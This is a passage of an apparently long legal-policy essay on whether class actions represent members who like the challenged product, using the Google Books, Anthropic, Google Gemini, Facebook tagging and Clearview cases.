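Chin quoted an older test under which a judge asks whether the named plaintiffs are forceful advocates and whether a substantial portion of the class would agree with them if given a choice. This makes members' wishes relevant but sets a low threshold. On that reading, Google's survey helped the plaintiffs, because Google itself estimated the class at hundreds of thousands of authors, and even the 14 percent who objected to scanning would have come to tens of thousands of people.

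The footnote about opting out was the weakest part of the opinion. Google argued on appeal that opting out would not save the tool, because if the class won, Google would have to contract with every copyright owner and could not continue the project in its existing form. In their depositions, Goulden and Miles had said they wanted the court to shut down the display of snippets, and Bouton had said he wanted this if it was necessary to avoid copyright violations. Their lawyers denied that the plaintiffs sought to dismantle Google Books. They said the plaintiffs wanted it to operate lawfully and mentioned a court-imposed licence as one possible remedy.

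How much a contented author stood to lose therefore depended on whether a court could limit its order to the books of authors who objected. Discussing the Guild's own right to sue, Chin wrote that a court could simply forbid Google to display snippets of the members' books. Library Copyright Alliance (2012), a group of library associations, argued that a class would make it virtually impossible to craft an injunction. For a single book Chin was right, since Google already removed books from snippet view on request. But a search index is more useful when it is more complete, and requiring Google to ask permission first would have removed every book whose owner nobody could find. The tool would probably still have survived in a smaller form, because a separate Google programme already displayed 2.5 million books with their publishers' permission.

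An author who was happy to be scanned could have given Google permission to keep its scan of her book, and would then have lost only the ability to search other people's. The plaintiffs similarly said that the academics were objecting as users of Google Books, not as authors. The academics' objection is stronger for the author of an obscure, out-of-print book. Google might never have asked for her permission, and if she had signed her rights over to a publisher, she might not have been able to give it.

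Grimmelmann saw the dispute as one about defaults, which would decide whether authors who wanted scanning or authors who did not had to fill in a form. He believed that Google's scanning was lawful but disagreed with most of its objections to the class. After both sides had filed their arguments, he wrote on Laboratorium that he agreed with its objection about representation. Samuelson and 81 other academics had written to Chin that they disagreed with the suit, its legal theory and the relief it sought. The plaintiffs replied that Miles could speak for academics because her late husband had written textbooks at Columbia. She had testified that she knew "a great many academics" and "a great many plain authors", and that all of them cared about copyright. Grimmelmann thought this reply proved the academics' point.

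### The question the appeals court left open

Google appealed, and on 1 July 2013 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set the certification aside in *Authors Guild Inc., et al. v. Google Inc* (2013). The judges wrote that Google's argument about unrepresentative plaintiffs "may carry some force", but they did not rule on it. They mentioned the survey only in a citation, where they called it "controverted" (disputed). They sent the case back for Chin to decide first whether Google's copying was fair use, since there might then be no need for a class. Fair use is the exception in copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

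The Second Circuit therefore never decided whether the survey, or the authors it counted, should have prevented class certification. It said the fair use ruling would help answer questions about commonality, typicality and whether common issues outweighed individual ones, but it did not list adequacy among them. It also left the plaintiffs free to seek certification again. A later court can cite the remark as a sign that the argument is serious, but the remark is not a holding and does not set out how many contented members would defeat a class.

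Later in 2013 Chin ruled that Google's use was fair. The Second Circuit unanimously agreed in October 2015 (Ingram, 2016, *Why the Authors Guild Is Still Wrong About Google's Book Scanning*). The judges reasoned that Google had copied the books for a new purpose, helping people to find them, and that the snippets gave readers too little text to replace the books. In April 2016 the Supreme Court declined the Guild's request to hear the case.

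The authors who liked being scanned thus kept the tool because Google won the case, not because of any ruling about representation. They had also continued to speak for themselves during the fair use appeal, when Authors Alliance filed a brief in July 2014 arguing that authors whose books are typically found in research libraries want readers to discover them through full-text search. Since there was no longer a class, the judgment formally bound only the Guild and the three named authors. Anyone else could still have sued, but would have faced a strong precedent.

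The fair use ruling is the part of the case that AI companies find useful, because it allowed Google to copy whole books for a purpose other than reading them. The Guild anticipated this. In its petition to the Supreme Court, it complained that Google was also using the scans for internal research, and it quoted a commentator who had imagined in 2008 that engineers would mine the world's books to build automated translation and voice recognition. The rejected settlement would have allowed such "non-display uses" even for books still in print.

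Poret's survey asked only about search and short excerpts, so the 58 percent cannot count as approval of training AI. An author could sensibly favour search and oppose training, because a search result sends readers to the author's book, while a system trained on the book may produce text that competes with it. The question about representation has since returned. Authors Alliance raised it in its 2025 brief in the Anthropic case, and in October 2025 the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) asked a federal court in California to certify a class in a copyright suit over Google's own generative AI.

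## Authors and AI training: the Anthropic and Gemini cases

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024, alleging that it had collected copies of their books from the internet without paying and had copied them again to train Claude without a licence. In late June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", but that using pirated copies to build a permanent library was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025).

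Judge Alsup's fair use ruling removed training, the subject on which authors disagree most, from the case before he certified a class. The class action that followed was about piracy. A novelist can be glad that Claude learned from her book and still think Anthropic should have bought a copy.

### What Anthropic downloaded, and whom the class covered

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup described how Anthropic acquired books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate collection called Books3. That June he used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to copy about five million files from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), after checking which files it already had. In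 2024 it began buying and scanning printed books instead.

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a damages class for the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. He refused to certify one for Books3 because the file names were too poor to identify many of the books, and one for the scanned books because his fair use ruling had left those authors little to win.

The class covered the owners of the right to copy any downloaded book that had an ISBN or an Amazon number and was registered with the US Copyright Office in time. An author and a publisher could both be members for the same book. Under a typical contract, the publisher holds the exclusive right to make copies and the author receives royalties in return, which makes the author a "beneficial owner" under copyright law. Alsup allowed only one award per book, however many people had a share in it.

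### Alsup's answer to the contented author

Anthropic argued that the three writers could not represent everyone in the class. It said that academics, researchers and writers who use language models "disagree with the position taken by plaintiffs" and benefit from systems like Claude. Alsup rejected this in a few lines. "Whoever would like Anthropic to take their books for free", he wrote, could still opt out if the class won and give Anthropic, or the whole world, a free licence.

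Judge Chin had said much the same about the authors who liked Google Books, but the answer fits the Anthropic case better because the relief was divisible. The class wanted money for each book, so an author could withdraw her book without affecting the claims for other books, and Claude would stay available even if the class won.

Whose preferences counted also depended on the type of class. The plaintiffs had asked Alsup to certify an injunctive class as an alternative, but he did not decide that request because the damages class was enough. He could not have told a contented author to opt out of an injunctive class.

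The licence is the weaker half of his answer, because many authors, including the named plaintiffs, have no right to grant one. Graeber's contract for *The Good Nurse* gave the publisher the exclusive right to reproduce the book in English, including in electronic form. If Graeber had admired Claude, he could have left the class, but the publisher would probably have had to give the permission. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) points out that older contracts often do not make clear who controls the use of a book for AI. An author in that position can decline to sue, but that does not amount to giving permission.

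The size of the claim was another difficulty. US copyright law lets a jury award up to $150,000 for each work when the infringement is wilful. Anthropic multiplied that by five million books to get $750 billion, which it called ruinous. Alsup replied that precedent from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, barred him from refusing to certify a class on the ground that the potential liability was enormous. This rule makes sense, since otherwise a company could escape a class action by infringing on a large enough scale. But it doesn't protect the contented author, who would lose Claude if a verdict bankrupted the company, whether or not she had opted out.

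The final list had 482,460 works, far fewer than five million. Damages would have been about $360 million at the ordinary legal minimum of $750 a work and about $72 billion at the maximum. A jury could have chosen any figure in between, or a lower one if it found that Anthropic had reasonably believed its copying was fair. A court can divide damages book by book, but they may still threaten a product that everyone shares, and the threat grows with the number of books.

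### Two groups of authors write to the appeals court

At the end of July 2025 Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the class certification before trial. It said the order put "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Two organisations that speak for authors then wrote to the court supporting opposite sides.

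Authors Alliance (2025), which has more than 3,000 members, filed on 7 August in support of Anthropic. Some of its founders had been among the academic authors who opposed the Google Books class, and it said that case had taught them how much inadequate representation can harm absent members. It also helps researchers who use computers to analyse large collections of text, who rely on the same fair use defence as Anthropic.

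In its commentary on the certification, Authors Alliance complained that Alsup had not looked into what rightsholders wanted. It said that a writer who uses fair use to make new work has different incentives from a publisher that earns money from existing books and fears competition from new ones, and that some of Claude's 18.9 million monthly users were authors. It also objected that Alsup had drafted the class definition himself after the parties had finished their written arguments, so nobody could challenge the wording. Tracing the owners would be hard too. The parties to the Google Books settlement had expected to spend $34.5 million on a registry to find them.

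The Authors Guild (2025) replied on 21 August, together with associations of thriller, romance, and science fiction and fantasy writers. The Guild, which by then had more than 16,000 members, argued that the case was about piracy and that authors and publishers were "almost unanimously united" against piracy. In 2021 the Guild, Amazon Publishing and Penguin Random House had together won $7.8 million from a pirate site called Kiss Library. The Guild wrote that anyone who did not want to enforce a copyright against Anthropic would "remain free to opt out".

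The Guild also answered the concern that copyright owners would be hard to trace. Google had scanned library books, many of them decades out of print, but most of the pirated files came from fairly recent ebooks, whose publishers are easy to find and usually know how to reach the authors. The Guild had given the plaintiffs' lawyers contact details for more than 40,000 authors and authors' estates, and 18 organisations had agreed to tell their members about the case. The Guild proved largely right. For 99.5 percent of the works on the list, the settlement administrator later sent notices that were not returned as undeliverable.

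In a long footnote, the Guild tried to show that Authors Alliance spoke for few authors. It described those authors as mainly academics with university salaries, who write for reputation and do not depend on book income. It cited its own survey, in which only 3 percent of authors thought AI companies should be able to use their work without consent. It also cited a survey of 850 academic authors, in which 3 percent supported such use with no conditions and another 3 percent supported it if the companies credited the authors.

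These figures are a problem for Authors Alliance, especially the second set, because academics are the authors it is best placed to represent. But neither survey included a question about a lawsuit. An author may think a company should ask permission first, give it when asked, and not want anyone to sue. As with Google's survey of authors a decade earlier, each side had evidence of what authors thought of a practice but little evidence of what they wanted a court to do. The figure of 18.9 million users does not help either, because nobody had counted how many of them were authors.

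The Guild and Authors Alliance were also arguing about different things. The Guild was right that the remaining claim concerned piracy, which is hard to defend as being in authors' interests. Authors Alliance was more worried that certification would force Anthropic to settle.

Anthropic and the writers signed the outline of a settlement within weeks, in August 2025, while the Ninth Circuit was still considering Anthropic's petition. No appeals court ruled on whether the three writers could represent contented authors, or on whether training Claude had been fair use. But authors who favour AI training lost less than Authors Alliance had feared, because Alsup's ruling in favour of training remained in place. As a trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts.

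### A settlement for 482,460 books

Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees and costs. If an author and a publisher both held rights in a book, they would usually share the payment. The list of eligible works was much shorter than the seven million files. Most of the pirated books were foreign or had no US copyright registration, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) on Writer Beware, a site the science fiction and fantasy writers' association runs to warn authors about scams.

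Alsup retired at the end of 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case. On 20 July 2026 she approved the settlement in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By mid-April, class members had claimed payment for 440,490 of the 482,460 works, or 91.3 percent. The 350 valid and timely opt-outs covered 1,802 works, or 0.37 percent of the list. The court received 54 objections or comments, and the judge overruled every objection.

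The 91.3 percent is the share of books claimed, not the share of authors who wanted the money, because one valid claim was enough to mark a book as claimed even if its other owner did nothing. On 19 March, eleven days before the deadline, people had claimed only about 54 percent of the works.

At the April count, about 40,000 works had neither a claim nor an opt-out. Some may belong to contented authors who wanted no part of the case, and others to heirs who never opened the letter. Interpreting such silence is a general problem in class actions, and these numbers do not solve it.

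### What the objectors wanted

The judge sorted the objections by subject and named the people who made them, so counting the names under each subject gives a fairly good picture of what the objectors wanted. The same person may appear in several rows, and some of the objectors were not class members.

| Objection | People or companies named |
|---|---|
| The money was too little | 20 |
| The class or the list of works should be wider | 29 |
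| The settlement should do more than pay money | at least 16 |
| The lawyers' fees or expenses were too high | 8 |
| The notice to members was inadequate | 4 |
| The plan for dividing the money or settling disputes was unfair | 2 |

Almost all of the roughly 50 objectors wanted more from Anthropic, either for themselves or for authors whom the settlement had left out. Some asked for more than money, including new licensing schemes and credit for authors in Claude's answers. One objector wanted AI models deleted, and another wanted an end to training on scanned books. One wanted the judge to make the parties go to trial. As the judge describes the objections, none of them defended the downloading or the training. The judge also noted that no objector challenged the three class representatives, although Anthropic and Authors Alliance had both said a year earlier that the three writers could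 not speak for the whole class.

This does not mean every author agreed with the suit. An author who approved of Anthropic's conduct had little to object to in this settlement. It did not restrain Claude and it offered her money, and objecting would have meant writing to a federal judge by a deadline. Google had once said that many authors might welcome such a result. Kelly, who felt flattered to find his books on the list, would have had to oppose a settlement that offered him money.

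An author sympathetic to Anthropic also could not easily give the money back. Alsup had said that authors who wanted Anthropic to have their books for free could achieve that, but under the settlement, refusing payment did not reduce what the company paid. The $1.5 billion was a minimum that did not fall if fewer claims were filed, and any surplus was to go to the other claimants if practical. If an author ignored the settlement, her share would probably go to other authors. If she opted out, she kept the right to sue Anthropic, but it still paid the same amount.

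The sharpest dispute about representation set authors against publishers, rather than supporters of AI against its critics. Lea Bishop, a law professor, argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers and the publishers had worked together to give publishers a share of money that belonged to authors. The Authors Guild disputed her account. Alsup had predicted that disputes over ownership would be very rare because authors and publishers "are in business together", and Authors Alliance had called his view of that relationship too rosy. Martínez-Olguín overruled Bishop's objection, holding that she lacked standing because she was not a class member.

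Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* reports that the most substantial objections came from people whom the settlement did not cover. The judge would not consider their objections, but she reminded them that they could still sue, because the settlement had released no claims over works missing from its list.

### Why authors opted out

Alsup had recommended that contented authors opt out, but the authors who opted out and then went public wanted to sue Anthropic for more. Roughly a third of those who opted out had joined separate suits by July 2026, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

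In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies together. They chose not to form a class because they wanted juries to set damages for each of them, up to $150,000 a work. They described class settlements as a way for companies to dispose of valuable claims cheaply. In June 2026 a group of 100 authors, estates and publishers filed *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, which also names the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a co-founder, Benjamin Mann. They asked for damages, an order against future infringement, and the destruction of infringing copies. Some of them had missed the deadline to leave the class and were still seeking permission to do so.

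Daniel Gilbert opted out of the settlement and sued on his own, which cancelled the claim that his publisher, Wiley, had submitted for the same book. Relief could be divided by book but not among a book's owners, so one owner's decision to leave removed the book for all of them. Gilbert is also asking the court to rule that Wiley cannot share anything he wins. Wiley would have lost its claim even if he had opted out because he admired Anthropic and did not want it to pay. Alsup did not mention this effect on other owners in his answer to the contented author, perhaps because the settlement rule did not yet exist.

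Some authors who left the settlement may not have made a clear choice. According to Writer Beware, a firm called ClaimsHero recruited authors for separate suits by promising larger awards, but did not adequately tell them that signing up would authorise it to remove them from the settlement. The court made it change its advertising. Other law firms also wrote to authors urging them to leave, according to the Authors Guild's *Opting out of the Anthropic Settlement*. Authors who heard from these firms had a financial reason to opt out, and no comparable group was writing to authors who liked Claude.

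The reasons of the other two-thirds are mostly unknown, though Joe Konrath, the thriller writer who wanted to halt Claude, published his. Some may have had a lawsuit planned, some may have disliked the settlement on principle, and a few may have done what Alsup suggested. A form that records only whether someone wishes to leave does not show which reason applied.

The judge accepted only two late requests from authors. One came from an author in Mexico who said she had not understood the English notice and who had suffered a stroke before she could send her form, and the other from her nephew and co-author, who had never received a notice. The judge turned down the rest, including one from an entertainment lawyer whom the administrator had written to three times. Her strictness matters to contented authors as much as to angry ones, since both had to understand the case and act by 9 February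 2026.

### What the settlement left Anthropic free to do

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to keep them. Users did not lose access to Claude. Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of either collection to train any model it had sold. It had stopped training on pirated books some time earlier, found that its models performed worse, and bought books to restore their performance.

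Class members gave up their claims over past copying, including any past use of their books for training. They kept all claims about the text Anthropic's models produce and about anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. But Anthropic did not promise to ask authors before training on their books in future, and it could still buy and scan books under Alsup's fair use ruling.

The Anthropic settlement was much safer for authors who ignored the notice than the rejected Google Books settlement. They lost claims for past copying but did not give the company a licence for future use. Judge Martínez-Olguín made this point when she overruled an objection that the release was too narrow.

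The result was mainly a payment for piracy. It pleased neither the authors who wanted to stop AI training nor those, like the members of Authors Alliance, who wanted a higher court to approve the practice. An author who uses Claude to write could take her share and keep using it, which is one reason a class with such mixed opinions held together.

### Google's case, and a class defined by lack of consent

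In *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, writers and visual artists are suing Google over the works it used to train its AI models, including Gemini. Their case shows why it is hard to avoid the problem of the contented author by leaving her out of the class. The obvious approach is to define the class as the people who did not consent, so that nobody would claim to speak for her.

If a copyright owner allowed Google to use a picture for training, that use did not infringe her copyright. A class of "everyone whose work Google copied unlawfully" would therefore contain only people who deserved to win, which lawyers call a fail-safe class. If the plaintiffs win, all the members share in the result, but if they lose, the class has no members, so the judgment binds nobody and each owner can sue Google again. The court also cannot tell whom to notify until it has decided the case.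 In April 2025 the judge struck out the plaintiffs' proposed class for being fail-safe.

An obvious fix is to define the class as everyone whose work Google used, whether or not they had agreed. The court could then identify the members before trial, and if Google won, the judgment would bind all of them. But the class would include people who had given permission and so have no claim. Google could ask to prove its permissions one work at a time, and a judge might conclude that the individual questions outweighed the common ones.

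Permission can take many forms. Some works carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, such as giving credit. People may dispute whether training a model meets those conditions. A photographer may have accepted a website's terms of service without reading them. An author may have signed a contract that lets her publisher license the book, so the publisher may have agreed to a use the author would have refused. In the Anthropic case, Authors Alliance argued that the company should be able to show, work by work, that it had permission for openly licensed books.

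Alsup largely avoided having to ask who had consented, because Anthropic had downloaded the books from LibGen and PiLiMi, which had no permission to give. Their catalogues listed the files, so he could define the class by facts that anyone could check. But this left out most of the owners. The list of works in the class covered about one-fourteenth as many works as the seven million files Anthropic had downloaded, although duplicates account for part of the difference. Authors who were content with the use of their books were still in the class unless they opted out.

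The plaintiffs in the Google case asked for certification in October 2025, and a dispute over subclasses was under way in the autumn of 2026. A court could in principle use subclasses to separate owners whose works raise a licence question from the rest. That would help with owners who have already given permission, because a contract or a public licence leaves a record. It would help less with owners who would have agreed if Google had asked. Because they gave no permission, the law treats them the same as owners who would have refused.

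A class defined by lack of consent therefore does not separate authors who support AI training from those who oppose it, though it seems designed to. Kelly would probably have said yes to Anthropic, but he had not been asked, so the class would still include him. He differs from an opponent of AI training in his preference, which he wrote down only after the settlement.

The Illinois disability case suggests another way to define the class. The parties there eventually limited it to people with a recorded request for community services, so a court could identify the members without deciding whose claims were valid. The copyright equivalent would be a class of owners who had told Google not to train on their work. Few of its members would be content with the training, and a court could limit its order to their works. But most owners did not know about the training and so could not have objected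 to it. This class would exclude them, leaving them to sue on their own.

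## Face recognition: the Facebook and Clearview settlements

In the Google case, nobody knew how many copyright owners would have agreed to AI training if the company had asked them. A 2021 settlement over photo tagging required Facebook to ask its users about face recognition, and by the company's count hundreds of millions of people said yes. A later settlement with Clearview AI, which runs a search engine for faces, promised the people in the company's database a share of its value but would not have required the company to ask them for permission.

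Both cases relied mainly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The law forbids a private company to collect a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan unless it first tells her in writing what it is collecting and why, and she signs a release. People can sue over violations for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, and can ask for an injunction.

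Under this law, a user can sue a company that did not ask her before using face recognition, even if she enjoys the feature. Facebook (2018) disputed that reading, telling the court that all three named plaintiffs had admitted suffering no harm and that many absent class members would not claim any either. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about an amusement park that took customers' thumbprints, that a person can sue without any injury beyond the violation itself.

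### Photo tagging, off by default

Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in June 2011. Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California described the feature in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018). When someone uploaded a photo, the software found the faces in it, adjusted them for size and angle, and turned each one into a string of numbers. It then compared those numbers with stored "face templates", which Facebook had calculated from users' earlier photos. If it found a match, Facebook suggested tagging that person.

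Donato certified a damages class of Illinois users for whom Facebook had created and stored a face template. Facebook argued that the three plaintiffs were inadequate because they knew almost nothing about the case. Unlike Google in the book-scanning case, Facebook did not argue that satisfied users made the class too divided, and Donato saw no apparent conflict of interest.

The class included users who liked being tagged but left out some of the people who had objected most clearly, those who had switched off Tag Suggestions before Facebook made a template of their face. Facebook made templates only for users who had not opted out of the feature, according to the Ninth Circuit's 2019 opinion upholding the class, reprinted in the *BIPA Petition Appendix* (2019).

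The parties first agreed on $550 million. Judge Donato refused to approve that deal, partly because it did not seem to require Facebook to change much. He approved a revised version on 26 February 2021, in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). Facebook would pay $650 million, or at least $345 for each person who filed a claim, and change how it used face recognition.

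Under the settlement, Facebook would turn face recognition off for every user who had not actively agreed to it, though anyone could choose to turn it on. It would delete the templates it already held for class members, unless a member gave express consent after reading a separate explanation of how Facebook would use her template. It would also delete the templates of members who had not used Facebook for three years. A Facebook product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

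The relief was divisible, because Facebook could delete one person's template and keep another's. The settlement turned face scanning off by default, where it had previously been on. Users who wanted it could turn it back on with a few clicks.

The feature did become less useful to her whenever a friend left the setting off, because the software could recognise a friend only if it held a template for that friend. Like the Goose Creek student who approved of the drug dogs, she had no right to what she lost, since it depended on scanning other people.

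Class members filed 1,571,608 claims, about 22 percent of an estimated 6.9 million people. Donato contrasted this with a typical rate of 4 to 9 percent in consumer class actions. The rate was closer to 17 percent of the roughly 9.4 million names on the notice list. Only 109 people opted out, roughly one in 63,000 members. Four people filed three objections, which Donato described as mainly about money. Two of them valued the class's case at about $1.88 billion. None of the four defended the tagging feature or asked the judge to abolish it.

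The design of the claims website partly explains the high claims rate. At Donato's suggestion, the lawyers consulted Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, who told them that people tend to do nothing when they can. A member who tried to leave the site without filing a claim then had to click a button acknowledging that her share would go to others. Donato called the response "extraordinarily positive", but members were responding to an offer of money, and a member could file for her $345 and turn face recognition back on the same day.

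### Why willing users lost the feature anyway

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, shut the system down. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice-president for artificial intelligence, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) that more than a third of Facebook's daily active users had opted in and that the company would delete the templates of more than a billion people. Fortune put the opted-in third at about 640 million in *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system* (2021). The billion presumably includes people who did not use Facebook every day.

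The opt-in figure is in one respect better evidence of what people wanted than Google's survey of 880 authors, because each user who opted in made a real choice about her own face. But it covers users worldwide, so it does not show how many of the Illinois class members wanted the feature. Pesenti did not say what users saw when they chose, and some may have agreed just to dismiss a message. The remaining two-thirds are even harder to interpret, since they include both people who refused and people who never looked at the setting.

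The settlement did not require the shutdown. Pesenti attributed the shutdown to growing public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuit. The $650 million settlement may still have influenced Meta, but so may other pressures. Fortune described the company as facing perhaps its biggest public relations crisis, after whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. Facebook had also begun scaling back face recognition in 2019.

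Users willing to have their faces recognized lost tag suggestions and alerts about photos of themselves that other people had posted. Blind users lost more, because Facebook's automatic photo descriptions had named people in about 4 percent of photos and now gave only the number of people shown. Pesenti acknowledged that it was valuable for a blind user to learn that the person in a photo was an old school friend. Meta planned to keep face recognition for narrower purposes, such as helping people back into locked accounts.

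The Facebook settlement let each user refuse face recognition, but it did not entitle anyone to keep using it. A company can respond to legal and political risk by withdrawing a product from everyone, including people who asked for it.

### A payment that grows with Clearview

Clearview collects photos from public websites, including social media, and converts the faces in them into numbers that a computer can search. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. By October 2021 the database held about ten billion images. The New York Times brought the company to public attention in January 2020, and lawsuits followed.

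Facebook's class members had used the product they were suing over, but most of Clearview's had not, because its customers were police forces, other government agencies and, for a time, private companies such as Macy's. A member who wanted Clearview to continue would usually have an indirect reason, such as being the victim of an unsolved crime. At the approval hearing, Clearview's lawyers said its service had helped the FBI search for victims of online child sexual abuse three times more effectively, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition service, web-scraping preserved with court approval*.

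The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already obtained limits on Clearview in a separate Illinois case, which it settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop giving private companies anywhere in the country access to its database, except in compliance with the Illinois law. It also agreed not to give Illinois state and local governments access for five years and to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces. The class action was therefore mostly about money, and the mediator, a retired judge, concluded that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

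The lawyers agreed instead on a payment equal to a 23 percent stake in the company. In the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who also oversaw the later years of the Illinois disability case, set out four events that could produce the money:

- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Clearview merges with another company or sells its business.
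- A court-appointed settlement master sells the class's right to the payment.
- The master demands 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, which he must do by 30 September 2027.

Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The lawyers would take 39.1 percent of whatever the class received. At the 2024 valuation, that would leave roughly $31.5 million for an expected 65,000 to 125,000 claims, or an average of about $250 to $485 per claim. Each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of the money, each claimant in California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

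The payment would roughly double if Clearview doubled in value before going public, apart from any dilution by new investors, and the class might get nothing if Clearview failed. The settlement placed no new limits on what the company could do. Each member would have little money at stake in Clearview's success, but the class lawyers would have about $20 million at the 2024 valuation. The settlement master would have a legal duty to protect the members' financial interest, which depended on Clearview selling more of the service they had sued over.

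### The objections and Coleman's answer

All eight original class representatives rejected the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had proposed alternatives, including settling only for limits on Clearview's conduct and continuing the case even if that bankrupted the company. The lead lawyers replaced the eight with four new representatives, who approved the settlement.

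Sixteen class members objected to the Clearview settlement, and 1,008 asked to be excluded. One objector, Lee, wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." She wanted the company to stop and did not want a small share of its profits. Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool also objected, and Public Citizen, the consumer group that represented them, said the deal in effect required members to endorse the activity they had called unlawful.

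The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. They said that it did nothing to stop Clearview, that its value was uncertain, and that a 23 percent stake would not "redirect the company's moral compass". They wanted people to have more control over their faces, but said they were not asking for a settlement that would keep the police from using the database.

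Coleman approved the settlement on 20 March 2025 and explained her reasons in May. She wrote that whether the class could get an injunction depended on the strength of its legal claims, not on what members wanted. Only four states' laws gave a basis for one, and the ACLU had already obtained most of what the Illinois law could provide. She took the worries about surveillance seriously and noted evidence that face recognition misidentifies Black people more often than white people, but also that it had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. She left the choice between these concerns to legislatures.

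She also relied on what she called a remarkably low level of opposition, but this reasoning is weaker. Clearview did not know the names of the people in its database, so the administrator could not write to them and relied mainly on online advertising, which it estimated had reached about 70 percent of American adults. People who saw an advertisement and did nothing did not thereby approve the settlement. Relative to claims, opposition was much higher than in the Facebook case, with at least one request for exclusion per 125 expected claims, compared with one per 14,400 at Facebook. As in the Anthropic settlement, the count does not show why people opted out.

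### The appeals court sets the deal aside

Weissman and Claypool appealed. By then 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that the states argued that if the court would not stop Clearview from using class members' faces, the settlement should at least let everyone in the nationwide class opt out of the database.

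On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, set the approval aside. Judge Hamilton (2026), writing for the three judges in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, objected to how the settlement divided the money. Members outside the four favoured states would get one share while Illinois members got ten, yet every representative who approved the deal came from a favoured state. A larger share for one group meant less for another, so the judges treated this as a fundamental conflict and required a separate representative, with a separate lawyer, for the nationwide-only members. They added that the ten-to-one ratio might turn out to be fair.

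The judges did not require separate representation for members who wanted Clearview stopped. They held that the lack of an injunction was not a reason to reject the deal, because the class would probably have had to win a trial to get one and might have bankrupted Clearview in the process. They also accepted giving the class a stake in Clearview. The objectors had quoted the legal scholar Margaret Schaack's criticism that such deals turn "victims into shareholders". Hamilton answered that the weight of this objection depended on the strength of the members' privacy claims, which no court had tested. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated.

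In a footnote, he mentioned Schaack's idea of a market in which members could sell their shares of the settlement to one another. A member who felt uneasy about profiting from Clearview could sell her share for immediate cash to a member who expected the company to grow. The sale would end her financial tie to Clearview, but her face would still be in the database, and the price she got would depend on the company's prospects.

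The case has gone back to Coleman, and the parties may negotiate a different kind of settlement. The judges told her to examine why the original representatives refused, and called their wholesale replacement a potential "red flag". Illinois members may now have less bargaining power. In 2024 the state limited damages to one recovery per person, however many scans a company made, and in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

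### Individual choice against a shared stake

| | Facebook | Clearview |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $650 million in cash | Value of a 23% stake, about $51.75 million in January 2024 |
| Claims | 1,571,608 | 65,000 to 125,000 expected |
| Requests to leave the class | 109 | 1,008 |
| Objections | 3 | 16 |
| Change to the product | Off unless the user turned it on | None |
| Outcome | Approved in 2021 | Approved in 2025, set aside in 2026 |

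Under the Facebook settlement, members who disagreed about face recognition could each decide whether it was used on their own faces, and all of them could take the money. Under the Clearview settlement, members who supported the company would have kept the product and received a payment. Members who opposed it could either accept money that depended on the company's success or leave the class and receive nothing, and leaving would not have removed them from the database. The usual problem is that a lawsuit overrides the wishes of members who disagree with it, but the Clearview settlement overrode the wishes of members who agreed with the lawsuit.

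Clearview could not simply have copied Facebook's remedy, because Facebook could ask users for permission through their accounts, while Clearview had no way to contact the people in its photographs. Requiring it to ask first would have removed most of the photographs from its database and, in practice, ended the product for everyone.

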